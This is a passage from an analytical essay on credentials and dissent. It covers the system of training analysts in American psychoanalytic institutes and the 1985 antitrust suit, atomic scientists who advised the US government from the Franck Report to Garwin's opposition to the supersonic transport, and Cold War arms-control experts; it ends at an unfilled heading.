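Douglas Kirsner, an Australian academic, began studying American psychoanalysis in the 1980s. He interviewed more than 150 members of the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsaA), some several times, and transcribed about a million words. He also attended meetings and searched archives, though the institutes were reluctant to release documents.

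Kirsner chose the four institutes in the association that he considered most important:

- New York's was the most prestigious and became a model for many others, especially after leading European analysts arrived as refugees from the Nazis.
- Boston's split in the 1970s.
- Chicago's had trustees who were not analysts and, for most of its history, a powerful director.
- Los Angeles's fought over newer theories from Britain, and the national association nearly closed it in the 1970s.

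Kirsner had expected to blame the bureaucracy that came with making psychoanalysis a branch of medicine, but he saw similar trouble in non-medical institutes abroad and among Jacques Lacan's feuding followers in Paris. At all four American institutes, the worst fights were about who could become a training analyst.

Kirsner concluded that psychoanalytic institutes were certifying knowledge they did not have. Analysts had no agreed way to measure one another's skill, so their standing depended on who had analyzed them. He called this "anointment" because authority passed privately from one person to the next, as in a religious order.

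The study is strong evidence that the position of training analyst caused conflict. It is weaker evidence that abolishing the position would end it, because all four institutes Kirsner studied had training analysts. Many of the people he interviewed had also taken part in the fights they described. He argues that the early analysts, who had short analyses and few rules, produced more original work than their far more numerous successors. That may be true, but the first people in a new field usually have the easiest discoveries to make.

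By the late 1990s the New York and Chicago institutes had become more open and democratic, and the two Boston institutes were on good terms. Kirsner thought the underlying problem remained, but the reforms show that institutes could become less closed without abolishing the position of training analyst.

### Kernberg on creativity

Otto Kernberg made similar criticisms from inside the profession. He wrote in a 1986 article, which Kirsner quotes, that candidates often learned in "an atmosphere of indoctrination", spending much time on Freud and little on other theorists, except those who were powerful locally. He thought institutes resembled a cross between a seminary and a trade school, and should be more like a cross between a university and an art academy.

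Part of his explanation was what he called a "radioactive" atmosphere. Patients in analysis often develop intense feelings toward the analyst, such as love, fear or rage, that come partly from earlier relationships. Analysts call this transference. An ordinary patient can avoid ever meeting the analyst socially, but candidates see their analyst at seminars and meetings, and the analyst's other patients may be their classmates and later their colleagues. The feelings spread through the institute, and candidates may idealize their own analyst's ideas and treat other approaches as threats.

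Kernberg (1996), in *Thirty Methods To Destroy The Creativity Of Psychoanalytic Candidates*, turned these complaints into satire. Kernberg was president of the IPA by the late 1990s, so the profession was not closed to all criticism. But he was already eminent when he wrote it, and a candidate who said the same things would have had much more to lose.

Reghintovschi, an analyst, interviewed members of the only psychoanalytic society in its country, which had 26 members. Four of the five interviewees described it as a family, and they feared that exclusion would destroy them professionally. The society's rules required members to maintain its good image in public. Reghintovschi attributes the members' conflicts to unconscious sibling rivalry, but she bases this on only three cases and on her interpretation of how colleagues behaved during the interviews. Her finding that members feared exclusion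 is easier to accept, because the interviewees described the fear themselves.

### Doctors only

American psychoanalysts also excluded people by profession. Agrawal (2024) reports in *It's time for physicians to return to psychoanalysis* that APsaA admitted only physicians from its founding in 1911 until 1989. Its members believed that Americans would accept psychoanalysis only as a treatment for a medical disorder. The rule would have excluded Otto Rank and Anna Freud.

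The strategy seems to have worked for a while. Kirsner notes that analysts headed half of the country's university psychiatry departments until the late 1960s. This is some of the best evidence from psychoanalysis for the influence view, though psychoanalysis was also fashionable and had few strong competitors.

By the early 1980s, psychologists and social workers provided much of America's psychotherapy, and many wanted psychoanalytic training. On March 1, 1985, four psychologists sued the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsaA), affiliated groups and the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA). Welch, the psychologist who organized the case, explains in the memoir *The Lawsuit* that they used antitrust law, which forbids businesses from conspiring to limit competition. APsaA would not let psychologists train at its institutes or let its teachers work elsewhere, and the IPA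 would not admit North American institutes run by psychologists.

APsaA argued that choosing students was a matter of academic freedom. But its documents mentioned "unwanted economic competition" from other therapists, and one of its officials testified that money had played a part. The judge, Jack Weinstein, refused to dismiss the case, finding "more than a hint of economic motive".

APsaA then claimed that it was already admitting people who were not doctors, and that they made up almost 40 percent of recent trainees. Welch was furious at first, then saw a way to settle, since APsaA would only have to promise to keep a policy it said it already had. In 1988 APsaA made that promise, stopped restricting where its members could teach, and paid about $650,000 in legal fees. The psychologists gave up their claim for damages, and the IPA agreed to accept their institutes.

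The case never went to trial, and Welch was on the winning side, but the membership clearly changed. Agrawal counts 34 training institutes and more than 3,000 members, including psychologists and social workers. Helen Desmond, one of the plaintiffs, became president of her institute within a few years. APsaA later apologized, and Welch warmly thanked its board in *Response from Bryant Welch to Lee Jaffe*.

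The settlement changed who could start training much more than it changed the training itself. A psychologist who entered an APsaA institute in 1990 still had to be analyzed by a training analyst, and at first nearly all training analysts had qualified under the old rules. Welch hopes that people from more varied backgrounds will make the profession humbler, but worries that many of today's analysts were analyzed by someone trained in "a culture of specialness and superiority".

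The institutes also opened up as demand for analysis was falling. Insurers were refusing to pay for long treatments, and drugs and shorter therapies were replacing analysis. In a survey of its institutes, APsaA (2022) listed the need for more candidates among their main problems. Agrawal, who chairs APsaA's committee on educating medical students, now wants to attract doctors back. The institutes may therefore have opened up partly because they needed students, and not only because of the lawsuit.

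### How the British society avoided a split

The British Psychoanalytical Society had many lay analysts and a different way of handling disputes. During the Second World War, followers of Anna Freud fought bitterly with followers of Melanie Klein, who traced mental conflict to the first months of life. Adler and Jung had left the movement over similar disagreements, but in London both sides stayed in one society, and each kept the right to train candidates.

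London is the best counterexample to the claim that credentials always let one group choose its successors, because neither side there could select the whole of the next generation. In Germany, only one side had the right to train analysts. According to Kirsner, Germany had no Kleinian analysts after the war because it had no Kleinian training analysts.

Sharing control kept both schools alive, but it may not have made individual candidates more independent. Anna Freud told colleagues in New York that London candidates all took the same first course, then, after about two years of analysis, chose a Freudian or a Kleinian one, following their own analyst's school "without fail". She blamed identification with the analyst, but candidates may have picked analysts whose ideas they already liked. Her remark also comes secondhand, from another analyst's 1972 article, which is weak evidence that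 there were no exceptions.

Tuckett (2026) argues in *A Parapraxis for Our Times* that psychoanalysts have become so tolerant that "anything goes", and that an accountable profession owes patients more. His evidence comes from about 300 workshops in which experienced analysts presented their sessions. Up to half used something like Freud's procedure, in which the patient speaks freely and the analyst tries not to focus on anything in particular. The others held something closer to an ordinary conversation. The workshops were not a formal sample, but they suggest that two patients could pay for "psychoanalysis" and receive quite different treatments.

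Tuckett's findings support clearer standards. They also suggest that the old standards achieved little, since long training and careful selection had not produced a common method. Training and selection can protect patients from obviously unsuitable therapists, but that doesn't show that the treatment helps. In APsaA's 2022 survey, institutes themselves asked for more research demonstrating that it does.

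### Proposals for reform

Kirsner would abolish the position of training analyst. Candidates could choose any analyst, who would have no part in assessing them. Institutes would judge candidates on their seminar work and supervised cases. The IPA has gone some way toward this by accepting a French model of training, in which people usually have their personal analysis before they apply.

Kernberg would keep formal assessment but make it more objective. According to Fayek (2017), he proposes a specialty board to test candidates' knowledge of theory, technical skill and "psychoanalytic attitude". The first two seem reasonable to test, but examiners could easily mistake disagreement for a poor attitude, so testing the third might bring back the old problem.

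Tuckett wants each institute to publish what it trains people to do and how that relates to Freud's method. Candidates could then compare institutes before choosing one. His proposal compares institutes with Freud's definition of psychoanalysis, and Freud thought that anyone who rejected its main theories should not call himself a psychoanalyst. But institutes could openly depart from that definition, and outsiders could more easily see when an institute was failing candidates for reasons it had not published.

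These arguments have not ended the old system. Rothstein, who recommends talking openly with candidates about their progress in *The Inevitability of Countertransferential and Other Personal Responses in Psychoanalytic Education* (2026), still holds the title of training analyst in New York. APsaA has also faced complaints about racism in the profession, and it sponsored an independent commission that surveyed and interviewed people in the field. APsaA's *Holmes Commission Final Report* (2023) recommended that institutes set up study groups to discuss the findings. Commissioning the inquiry was a sign of openness, but study groups leave the institutes to decide what to change.

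### Credentials that open a field

Psychoanalytic training lacked most of the safeguards that let strangers qualify through a driving test. A driving examiner did not teach the learner, has no stake in the result, and checks skills that anyone can look up, and learners who dislike their instructor can find another. In psychoanalysis, the people who taught candidates also judged them and later sent them patients, and a failed candidate had no public standard to show that the institute was wrong.

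A movement can stay closed even when outsiders grant its credential. American psychoanalysis required a medical degree, which universities awarded, not psychoanalysts. The requirement still shut out thousands of able people, because the degree had too little to do with the work. Lay analysts, who had no medical degree, had been treating patients in Europe since the movement's early years.

The conditional view therefore has to cover what a credential tests as well as who grants it. A useful credential measures something the job requires, and a candidate can earn it while openly disagreeing with the people who award it. Institutes could check the second point in their own records by counting how many graduates ended up in a different school from their analyst, and how many of those became training analysts.

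## Can government advisers still dissent? The atomic scientists

Psychoanalytic candidates who disagreed with their institutes risked their careers, but scientists who advise a government can often disagree quite freely, provided they do it in private. They can read secret documents and object directly to the people who will decide. But if those people ignore the objection, the public may never learn of it, and officials can imply that their experts agreed with them. The American scientists who built the atomic bomb won a public campaign in 1946, and for much of the next quarter century the most prominent of them worked mainly as confidential advisers.

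### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, helped start American research on the atomic bomb in 1939, when he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some scientists in the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret program to build the bomb, now doubted that the United States should use it on Japan.

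The laboratory's director let the physicist James Franck lead a study of the bomb's social and political effects. As von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer*, Franck, Szilard and five colleagues predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first.

The Franck Report went to a committee under the Secretary of War, which asked four senior scientists whether a demonstration could make Japan surrender as effectively as bombing its cities. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. The four answered honestly that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Von Hippel points out that the committee did not ask about Franck's main concern, which was what the Soviet Union would conclude from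 a surprise attack.

Szilard also tried to bypass official channels. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes how he used contacts in Kansas City to get a meeting at the White House with the new president, Harry Truman. Truman sent him to James Byrnes instead, who was soon to be Secretary of State. Szilard argued against bombing Japan and suggested that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression.

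In July Szilard organized a petition to Truman, but it probably never reached him. Secrecy made it hard to collect signatures. According to the Nuclear Museum, few people at any site knew enough about their own work to consider signing. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, later searched for evidence he could use to punish Szilard but found none.

### The campaign for civilian control

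The scientists could speak more openly once the war was over, and in October 1945 they found a cause in the fight over the May-Johnson bill. The War Department had drafted the bill, which would have put all atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison. Oppenheimer and two other eminent physicists, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, urged Congress to pass it quickly, but many younger scientists feared that it would bring military secrecy into university laboratories.

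By the end of the month, groups from the project's main sites had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were 35 or older (Drueding, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, 2004). Most of the senior scientists who already advised the government did not join.

The Federation's members wanted civilian control, less secrecy and an international system to control atomic weapons. According to the science writer Garisto, the laboratories agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week. Reporters and members of Congress were eager to talk to the scientists, and by the end of November Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. Congress tightened the secrecy rules in McMahon's bill after a spy scandal,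 but the bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and put a civilian commission in charge.

The scientists had won civilian control but lost much of the openness they wanted. The new commission, though civilian, went on to produce thousands of nuclear weapons.

International control failed completely. In 1946 Oppenheimer was the main drafter of a proposal that the United States revised and took to the United Nations. The Soviet Union wanted its own bomb before accepting a plan that might leave the Americans with the only ones, and the talks deadlocked. Drueding thinks international control was the goal the scientists most wanted and least knew how to pursue. They could alarm American voters, but those voters could not put pressure on Joseph Stalin.

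### How the movement faded

After the Act passed, public interest fell and many of the scientists went back to research and teaching. It is hard to say how many members the early groups had or how fast they lost them, but by 1950 a lack of money and political attacks had almost shut the movement down. The Federation survived in a weaker form until new leaders revived it in 1970.

Meanwhile, the government was becoming physics' main source of money. Brooks writes in *Issues in High-Level Science Advising* that advisory committees became politically important after the war as federal research spending grew. A professor might now advise an agency that funded their own laboratory. The professor and the laboratory's staff had more to lose in a public quarrel than the young scientists of 1945 did.

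Advisers and weapons researchers also needed security clearances, which the government could withhold. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement or in left-wing causes had more trouble getting them. The physicist Edward Condon, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, faced hearings before a congressional committee that accused him of associating with spies. The committee never proved its accusation, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

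The movement also disciplined itself. In 1946 its public education committee fired its director, Daniel Melcher. Drueding concludes from FBI files that the committee wanted to remove any possible Communist influence, though the committee denied this. Later memos told members to separate their political opinions carefully from scientific facts. That is usually good advice, but it was also a partial concession to critics who thought scientists should stay out of politics.

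In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, those who wanted limits on the arsenal thought holding back would show that America sincerely wanted to end the arms race. Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the weapon, thought the race would continue until the political conflict behind it ended. Most of this argument was secret, and in January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead.

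Oppenheimer's position was held against him four years later. In the spring of 1954 a government board held closed hearings on whether he should keep his security clearance. It examined his Communist friends and relatives, a false story he had told security officers during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against him, and the commission upheld the result by four votes to one. The commissioners in the majority said they had relied on his character and associations, not his advice. But the board had openly criticized his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, so other advisers had reason to fear that objections kept secret from the public could still be used against them. In 2022 the Department of Energy voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

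### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Advisers' prospects improved in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower soon created the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). The physicist Richard Garwin, who worked for IBM and served two four-year terms on the committee, describes its routine in *Experience with the President’s Science Advisory Committee* (Garwin, 2012). Its eighteen members met two days a month, and about a dozen panels of outside experts studied subjects such as missiles, aircraft and pesticides. The members had high-level security clearances but kept their ordinary jobs.

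Bridger (2011) finds in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that most of the Manhattan Project generation welcomed this work. They had disagreed with several government decisions, including the treatment of Oppenheimer, but they trusted in persuasion and used the channels available to them. This sometimes worked, as when PSAC members helped win support for the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests.

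During the Vietnam War, officials could easily miss or misuse such advice. In 1969 PSAC's Vietnam panel heard from Chester Cooper, who had handled the war on the White House staff. Cooper had never heard of the committee, although its offices were in the same building and three of its panels had been working on the war at the time.

Another group of scientists wrote a secret report in 1966 arguing that the bombing of North Vietnam was not working. The report seems to have influenced the Secretary of Defense, but he failed to convince President Johnson. The scientists had also proposed an electronic barrier as a more effective alternative. The military built part of it and kept bombing. One leader of the study, who later resigned from every advisory post, said, "I was a dupe." The chemist George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, also resigned over the war, but quietly, so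 the public learned little from his protest.

### Garwin and the supersonic transport

Advisers who disagreed with a final decision were expected to keep quiet or leave. Primack and von Hippel's *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974) examines why advisers complied. Some compared themselves to lawyers, who keep a client's secrets. Others thought an elected president had the right to decide, or that a lone scientist could not win a public fight. Primack and von Hippel, both physicists, replied that a science adviser should serve the country and not just the administration.

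They took more seriously the fear that an adviser who spoke out would lose all future influence and might be replaced by a "yes man". But they thought advisers usually overestimated how much they would achieve later. In most of the controversies they studied, advisers had stayed silent or complained only mildly.

Garwin was an exception. In 1969 President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that Boeing was developing with federal money. The plane would produce a sonic boom along the whole supersonic part of its route. Government officials conducted one review, and a panel of outside experts led by Garwin conducted the other. Garwin's panel recommended that the government stop paying for the plane. Nixon went ahead anyway, and the White House kept the panel's report secret.

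Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had also privately opposed the plane. In April 1970 he wrote to a congressman that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that Garwin's report was "highly critical". *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) reports that he told another congressman, "I am a soldier," and said he would support the president's decision.

DuBridge's public references to the report led several congressional committees to invite Garwin to testify. He explained the technical facts without revealing the report or directly accusing officials of misrepresenting it. He told the committees that whenever Boeing failed to meet the contract's requirements, the aviation agency had written easier ones, and that the plane would be as loud at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members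 of Congress who supported the project.

Garwin could do this partly because he was not a full-time member of the president's staff. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, drew this distinction in a conversation recorded in the Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*. Wiesner had considered himself the president's assistant and therefore unable to oppose him, but thought part-time committee members had much less obligation.

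The House approved money for the SST in 1970 by 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it that December, and Congress ended the project in 1971. A few weeks later a court ruled that the White House science office had to obey the Freedom of Information Act, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971). The government then released Garwin's report, too late to affect the votes.

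Garwin had a lot of help from outsiders. William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard-MIT physics laboratory, had spent his evenings since 1967 running the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. He used only public information and built a membership of about 4,000. Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the booms themselves were the key to the opposition's victory. In 1964, the government had shown people what to expect by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained.

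Expert criticism had failed on its own. The officials' review, also unfavorable, had become public before Congress voted in 1969 but barely changed the result. By late 1970 the environment had become an election issue and the budget was tight. Garwin's service as an adviser then gave weight to criticisms that many voters already wanted to hear.

### The end of the committee

Other PSAC members testified against Nixon's plan for a missile defense system. Some had first asked DuBridge whether they should resign. He consulted Nixon and told them to stay, because Congress needed to hear their personal views. But Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote on a memo, "We must get PSAC out of strategy." Nixon abolished the committee in early 1973.

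Garwin thinks that the conflict over missile defense probably contributed to this and that White House staff also resented the SST testimony. Bridger argues more definitely that Nixon dismantled the advisory system because a few advisers had opposed him publicly and persuasively. She adds that later advisers came more often from military and industrial work and that officials often expected them to approve decisions already made.

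Defenders of silence can therefore say that Garwin and his colleagues won the argument over the SST but lost scientists' best position in government. By 1973, however, that position had less influence than it once had. The White House had already ignored the advice on the SST and wanted the committee kept away from nuclear strategy, so silence might have preserved the committee's meetings but not much of its influence.

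### Co-optation, repression or the Cold War

Co-optation explains part of this history. But scientists with official positions were already more cautious than those without them in 1945, before PSAC or the boom in federal research money. Some of that difference came from selection, since officials gave seats to people they already trusted. Oppenheimer, who lost his clearance after opposing the hydrogen bomb, is also hard to describe as co-opted.

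Political repression clearly made dissent more dangerous, but it does not fully explain why the movement faded. Public interest fell soon after the 1946 victory, before the worst investigations, and the scientists had already defeated the bill that brought them together. Repression probably did more to stop the movement from recovering than to start its decline. After the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to giving bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, the FBI placed scientists who favored arms control under heavy surveillance.

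The Cold War is the best explanation for the failure of international control. Stalin had started a bomb program in 1943 and gave it much higher priority after Hiroshima. A larger Federation could hardly have persuaded him to stop. But the Cold War does not explain why advisers kept their objections to American policy private, because public dissent was still possible. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, who held no government post, and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against nuclear tests, although the Senate later questioned him about whether Communists had helped.

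### Do only decision-makers matter?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis drew a harsher lesson in a report on Szilard, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and other scientists who failed to influence nuclear policy. They concluded that people can "reliably affect" decisions only if they hold the power to make them, according to Langosco's *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (2022). Langosco applied the lesson to AI, where researchers who fear a catastrophe may not be the people who decide whether to build a much larger model. Langosco was not fully convinced by it, but was surer of the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work with.

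The campaign of 1945 and 1946 counts against the stronger version. Young scientists without official power defeated a bill that the War Department had drafted and Truman had at first supported. In the Palladium article, Lerangis concedes that Szilard's campaign worked "to an extent", but points out that the law gave control to civilians rather than scientists. This was a defeat for Szilard, who had dreamed of a ruling class of scientists, but the Federation had publicly demanded civilian control and got it.

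Lerangis's own example of a successful insider also counts against the claim. In 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush won over people in the military, Congress and the White House, then got Roosevelt's approval for a new weapons research agency in less than ten minutes. Bush succeeded by persuading the person who had the power to decide. Eisenhower, by contrast, was president and badly wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, but never got one.

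One victory does not show that scientists can win "reliably", the word Burja and Lerangis used, but presidents often fail by that standard too. It is more useful to compare the scientists' position in 1946 with Szilard's a year earlier. In 1946, Congress had not yet decided, the public was paying attention, and McMahon was willing to sponsor an alternative. Szilard had none of these advantages when he asked a few officials to change a secret military plan near the end of a war.

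### What the archives could show

The atomic scientists' experience suggests that advisers can dissent in public if they have another job, can make their case without revealing secrets, and have outside allies who will use what they say. Having another job does not guarantee that they will keep their access. Oppenheimer remained director of a research institute in Princeton after 1954, but his career as a government adviser was over.

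Historians could test the co-optation explanation by comparing scientists' private letters, confidential memos and public statements before and after their appointments. If their memos stayed critical while their public statements grew milder, the rules or the fear of losing access had restrained them. If their private letters softened too, they may have changed their minds, for good reasons or bad ones.

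To measure repression, historians could combine the Federation's membership lists with security files. If repression drove members out, those whose jobs required clearances should have left sooner than other members, especially after 1947. Soviet records could show whether Stalin ever seriously considered international control. White House memos from 1970 to 1973 would be the most useful evidence on the end of PSAC. Interviews such as Aaserud's *Richard Garwin* (1986) can show how the committee worked, but even its members could only guess at why Nixon closed it.

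## Do insiders lower their aims? The Cold War arms-control community

In 1945 the atomic scientists wanted to put atomic weapons under international control, and advisers who kept their objections private could still want that. Later peace groups wanted countries to give the weapons up. But around 1960, many of the Americans who worked on nuclear policy began to assume that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep large arsenals, and they tried to make those arsenals less likely to lead to war.

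Critics say this was mission drift, because people who wanted a place in government dropped abolition, the demand that governments liked least. Defenders say the specialists learned that abolition was out of reach, and perhaps dangerous, and found something useful to do instead. The disagreement is about whether the smaller aim was a step toward the larger one or a replacement for it, and whether the reasons for the change would have convinced someone with no job at stake.

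### From disarmament to arms control

Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. In the 1950s both superpowers officially favored it, and in 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed that all countries disband their armed forces within four years. The two governments could never agree on how to inspect each other, and probably neither expected to.

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist in his early twenties, set out the alternative in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They began from the fact that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants. They defined arms control as military cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less expensive to prepare for. They left open whether this would require fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones.

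Suppose two countries each keep ten nuclear bombers on a single airfield. One bomb could destroy all ten, so whichever country attacks first can wipe out the other's force and lose nothing. Strategists call this a first-strike incentive. Even if neither country wants a war, in a crisis each knows that waiting could be fatal and that the other is thinking the same thing, so a false radar warning might be enough to start one. If both countries move their bombs to submarines that the other cannot find, attacking first no longer protects the attacker, because the victim's submarines will survive to strike back. Neither side then has to rush to attack, even though both have as many weapons as before.

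Oddly, this reasoning implied that very deep cuts might be risky. If each country kept only two bombers, a government that had secretly hidden three more could overpower the other, but three hidden bombers would matter little if each side had hundreds. Defenses could also be dangerous, because a shield that would fail against a hundred missiles might stop the ten that survived a surprise attack. A country that built one could therefore appear to be preparing to strike first.

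The theory also implied that Americans should want Soviet weapons to be safe from attack. In *The emergence of cooperation*, a study of these specialists, the political scientist Adler (1992) notes that most senior officers found such ideas "odd", because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces at all. This suggests that the specialists were not just telling the military what it wanted to hear.

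### Seminars, agencies and Pugwash

Many of the strategists worked at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded mainly by Air Force contracts. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, showed how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their bases. The physicists came from the wartime laboratories and from summer studies sponsored by the military. According to Adler, time in one of these remained a useful qualification for advising the government, so it served as a kind of informal credential. In 1960 a summer study and a joint Harvard–MIT seminar brought the physicists and strategists together, and Schelling and Halperin's book came out of the summer study. The next year Congress gave the new specialty a permanent office in Washington by creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose name kept disarmament as an aim alongside arms control.

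At least one prominent member, Jerome Wiesner, seems to have come to arms control because of what he learned about nuclear defense. Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, directed the staff of a secret 1957 study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. He wrote that its conclusions convinced him that such protection was not really feasible and that both countries would suffer terribly whatever they spent on defense.

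American specialists also met their Soviet counterparts at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. The meetings grew out of a manifesto against nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had issued two years earlier. Scientists attended as individuals, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments. But the Soviet participants needed official permission to come, and some of the Americans advised the White House, so what people said there could reach both governments.

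Adler describes the arms controllers as several factions that joined forces against common rivals, such as strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. They did not all have the same final aim. Some scientists who favored disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. The peace group SANE had a radically different idea of peace but sometimes helped the arms controllers.

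### Evidence that experts shaped the treaties

Political scientists call such a network of experts an epistemic community. Its members share values, standards of evidence, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Most arms controllers believed that a badly arranged balance of weapons could cause a war by itself, and they wanted agreements that would make the balance safer.

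The first big agreement was the 1963 test ban. Talks had stalled over underground explosions, which could be mistaken for earthquakes on instruments. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union feared they would spy. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic recording stations, which would reduce the need for visits. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December and offered two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted more inspections, and in the end the two governments banned tests everywhere except underground.

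Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that networks of scientists and physicians across the Cold War divide influenced Soviet arms-control policy. A reviewer in Physics Today found the argument powerful and praised the book's detailed account of how Khrushchev's position on testing developed, but added that officials on both sides had tended to dismiss these scientists as amateurs. The automatic stations show that an idea from a private meeting could reach the top of the Soviet government within months, although the final treaty worked by avoiding the question the stations were meant to answer.

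The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a better case, because it put the specialists' strangest idea into law. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defenses would drive both sides to build more missiles. Soviet officials were slow to agree. When American leaders proposed limits on defenses in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily replied that the attacking missiles were the problem. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed each country to defend only two sites. Adler concludes that a group of American experts developed the theory, their government adopted it as its negotiating position, and it then spread to Moscow and became the starting point for the treaty.

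The public helped the experts both times. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021), in *Once More Into the Breach*, credit the test ban partly to thousands of scientists who gave technical support to a public already worried about fallout. They think Congress listened to scientific critics of missile defense because the Army had proposed putting nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs. All three are physicists who campaign on nuclear weapons, so they have some reason to rate such efforts highly, but the Army's plan did provoke local protests.

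### The explanation from state interests

A simpler explanation is that both governments acted in their own interests. Structural realists, whom Adler was arguing against, explain what states do mainly by their relative power and need for security. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both leaders, and the test ban limited them little because they could keep testing underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Missile defenses were expensive and did not work well. The Senate had also narrowly allowed President Nixon to start building an American system in 1969, which gave Moscow a good reason to trade away its own.

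Adler's best answer is that a government can want to survive without knowing whether a missile shield would make it safer. In 1967 American and Soviet leaders had much the same interest in avoiding destruction but drew opposite conclusions about defenses. Someone had to argue that a shield was dangerous before a government could decide that banning it was in its interest. But governments hear many arguments, and they may pick the one that supports what they already favor because of cost and fear.

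Soviet records could help separate the two explanations, but in an interview recorded in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista said that the archives held less than one might hope. Historians therefore rely partly on participants, who are likely to remember their own conversations as important. It seems most likely that the experts influenced what the treaties contained, while political interests had more influence on when governments signed them. Later experience fits this. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, finds that a similar network supported several promising programs. Many still faltered, which people have usually blamed on high-level politics.

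### The critics and the freeze campaign

The simplest criticism of arms control is that the arsenals grew. In a 2019 lecture, the physicist Zia Mian estimated that the world had about 40,000 nuclear weapons in the late 1960s and 70,300 in 1986. The American total had already peaked, at over 30,000, so the later growth was mostly Soviet. But both countries were adding warheads to their long-range missiles, which the 1972 agreements allowed because they limited launchers, not warheads.

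This made the balance more dangerous by Schelling's reasoning. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for every one it destroys. If each carries three, the attacker can threaten all 100 enemy missiles with 34 of its own and still have 66 left. The arms controllers had therefore failed by their own standard as well as by the abolitionists'.

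Critics also say that abolition disappeared from practical politics. The nuclear powers that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Mian lists smaller steps that were supposed to lead to disarmament but never did. The US Senate refused in 1999 to ratify a ban on all nuclear tests, and talks on ending the production of bomb material, which the United Nations approved in 1993, had still not begun. Campaigners and states without nuclear weapons initiated the treaty banning them, which 122 countries agreed on in 2017.

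In the United States, outside pressure had returned in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Anyone could understand this "freeze" without knowing how many warheads a missile carried. In June 1982 perhaps a million people marched to Central Park in New York to demand an end to the arms race, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution. Kleidman's study showed how much the campaign owed to its volunteers, but scientists were also involved. Mian and colleagues mention the astronomer Carl Sagan and others, who warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years.

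The freeze never became policy, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, easily won re-election in 1984. That January, though, he had declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The freeze campaign may have pushed him to say so in public, but he also hated nuclear weapons for reasons of his own.

In October 1986 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik and discussed abolishing their nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Reagan would not give up a planned missile shield. The conversation alarmed Margaret Thatcher and many Western strategists, who thought the threat of nuclear retaliation kept larger Soviet armies out of Western Europe. They had a serious argument, but Reykjavik is also some of the best evidence for the critics, because much of the profession hoped the two leaders would stop talking about abolition.

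### War avoided, warheads cut

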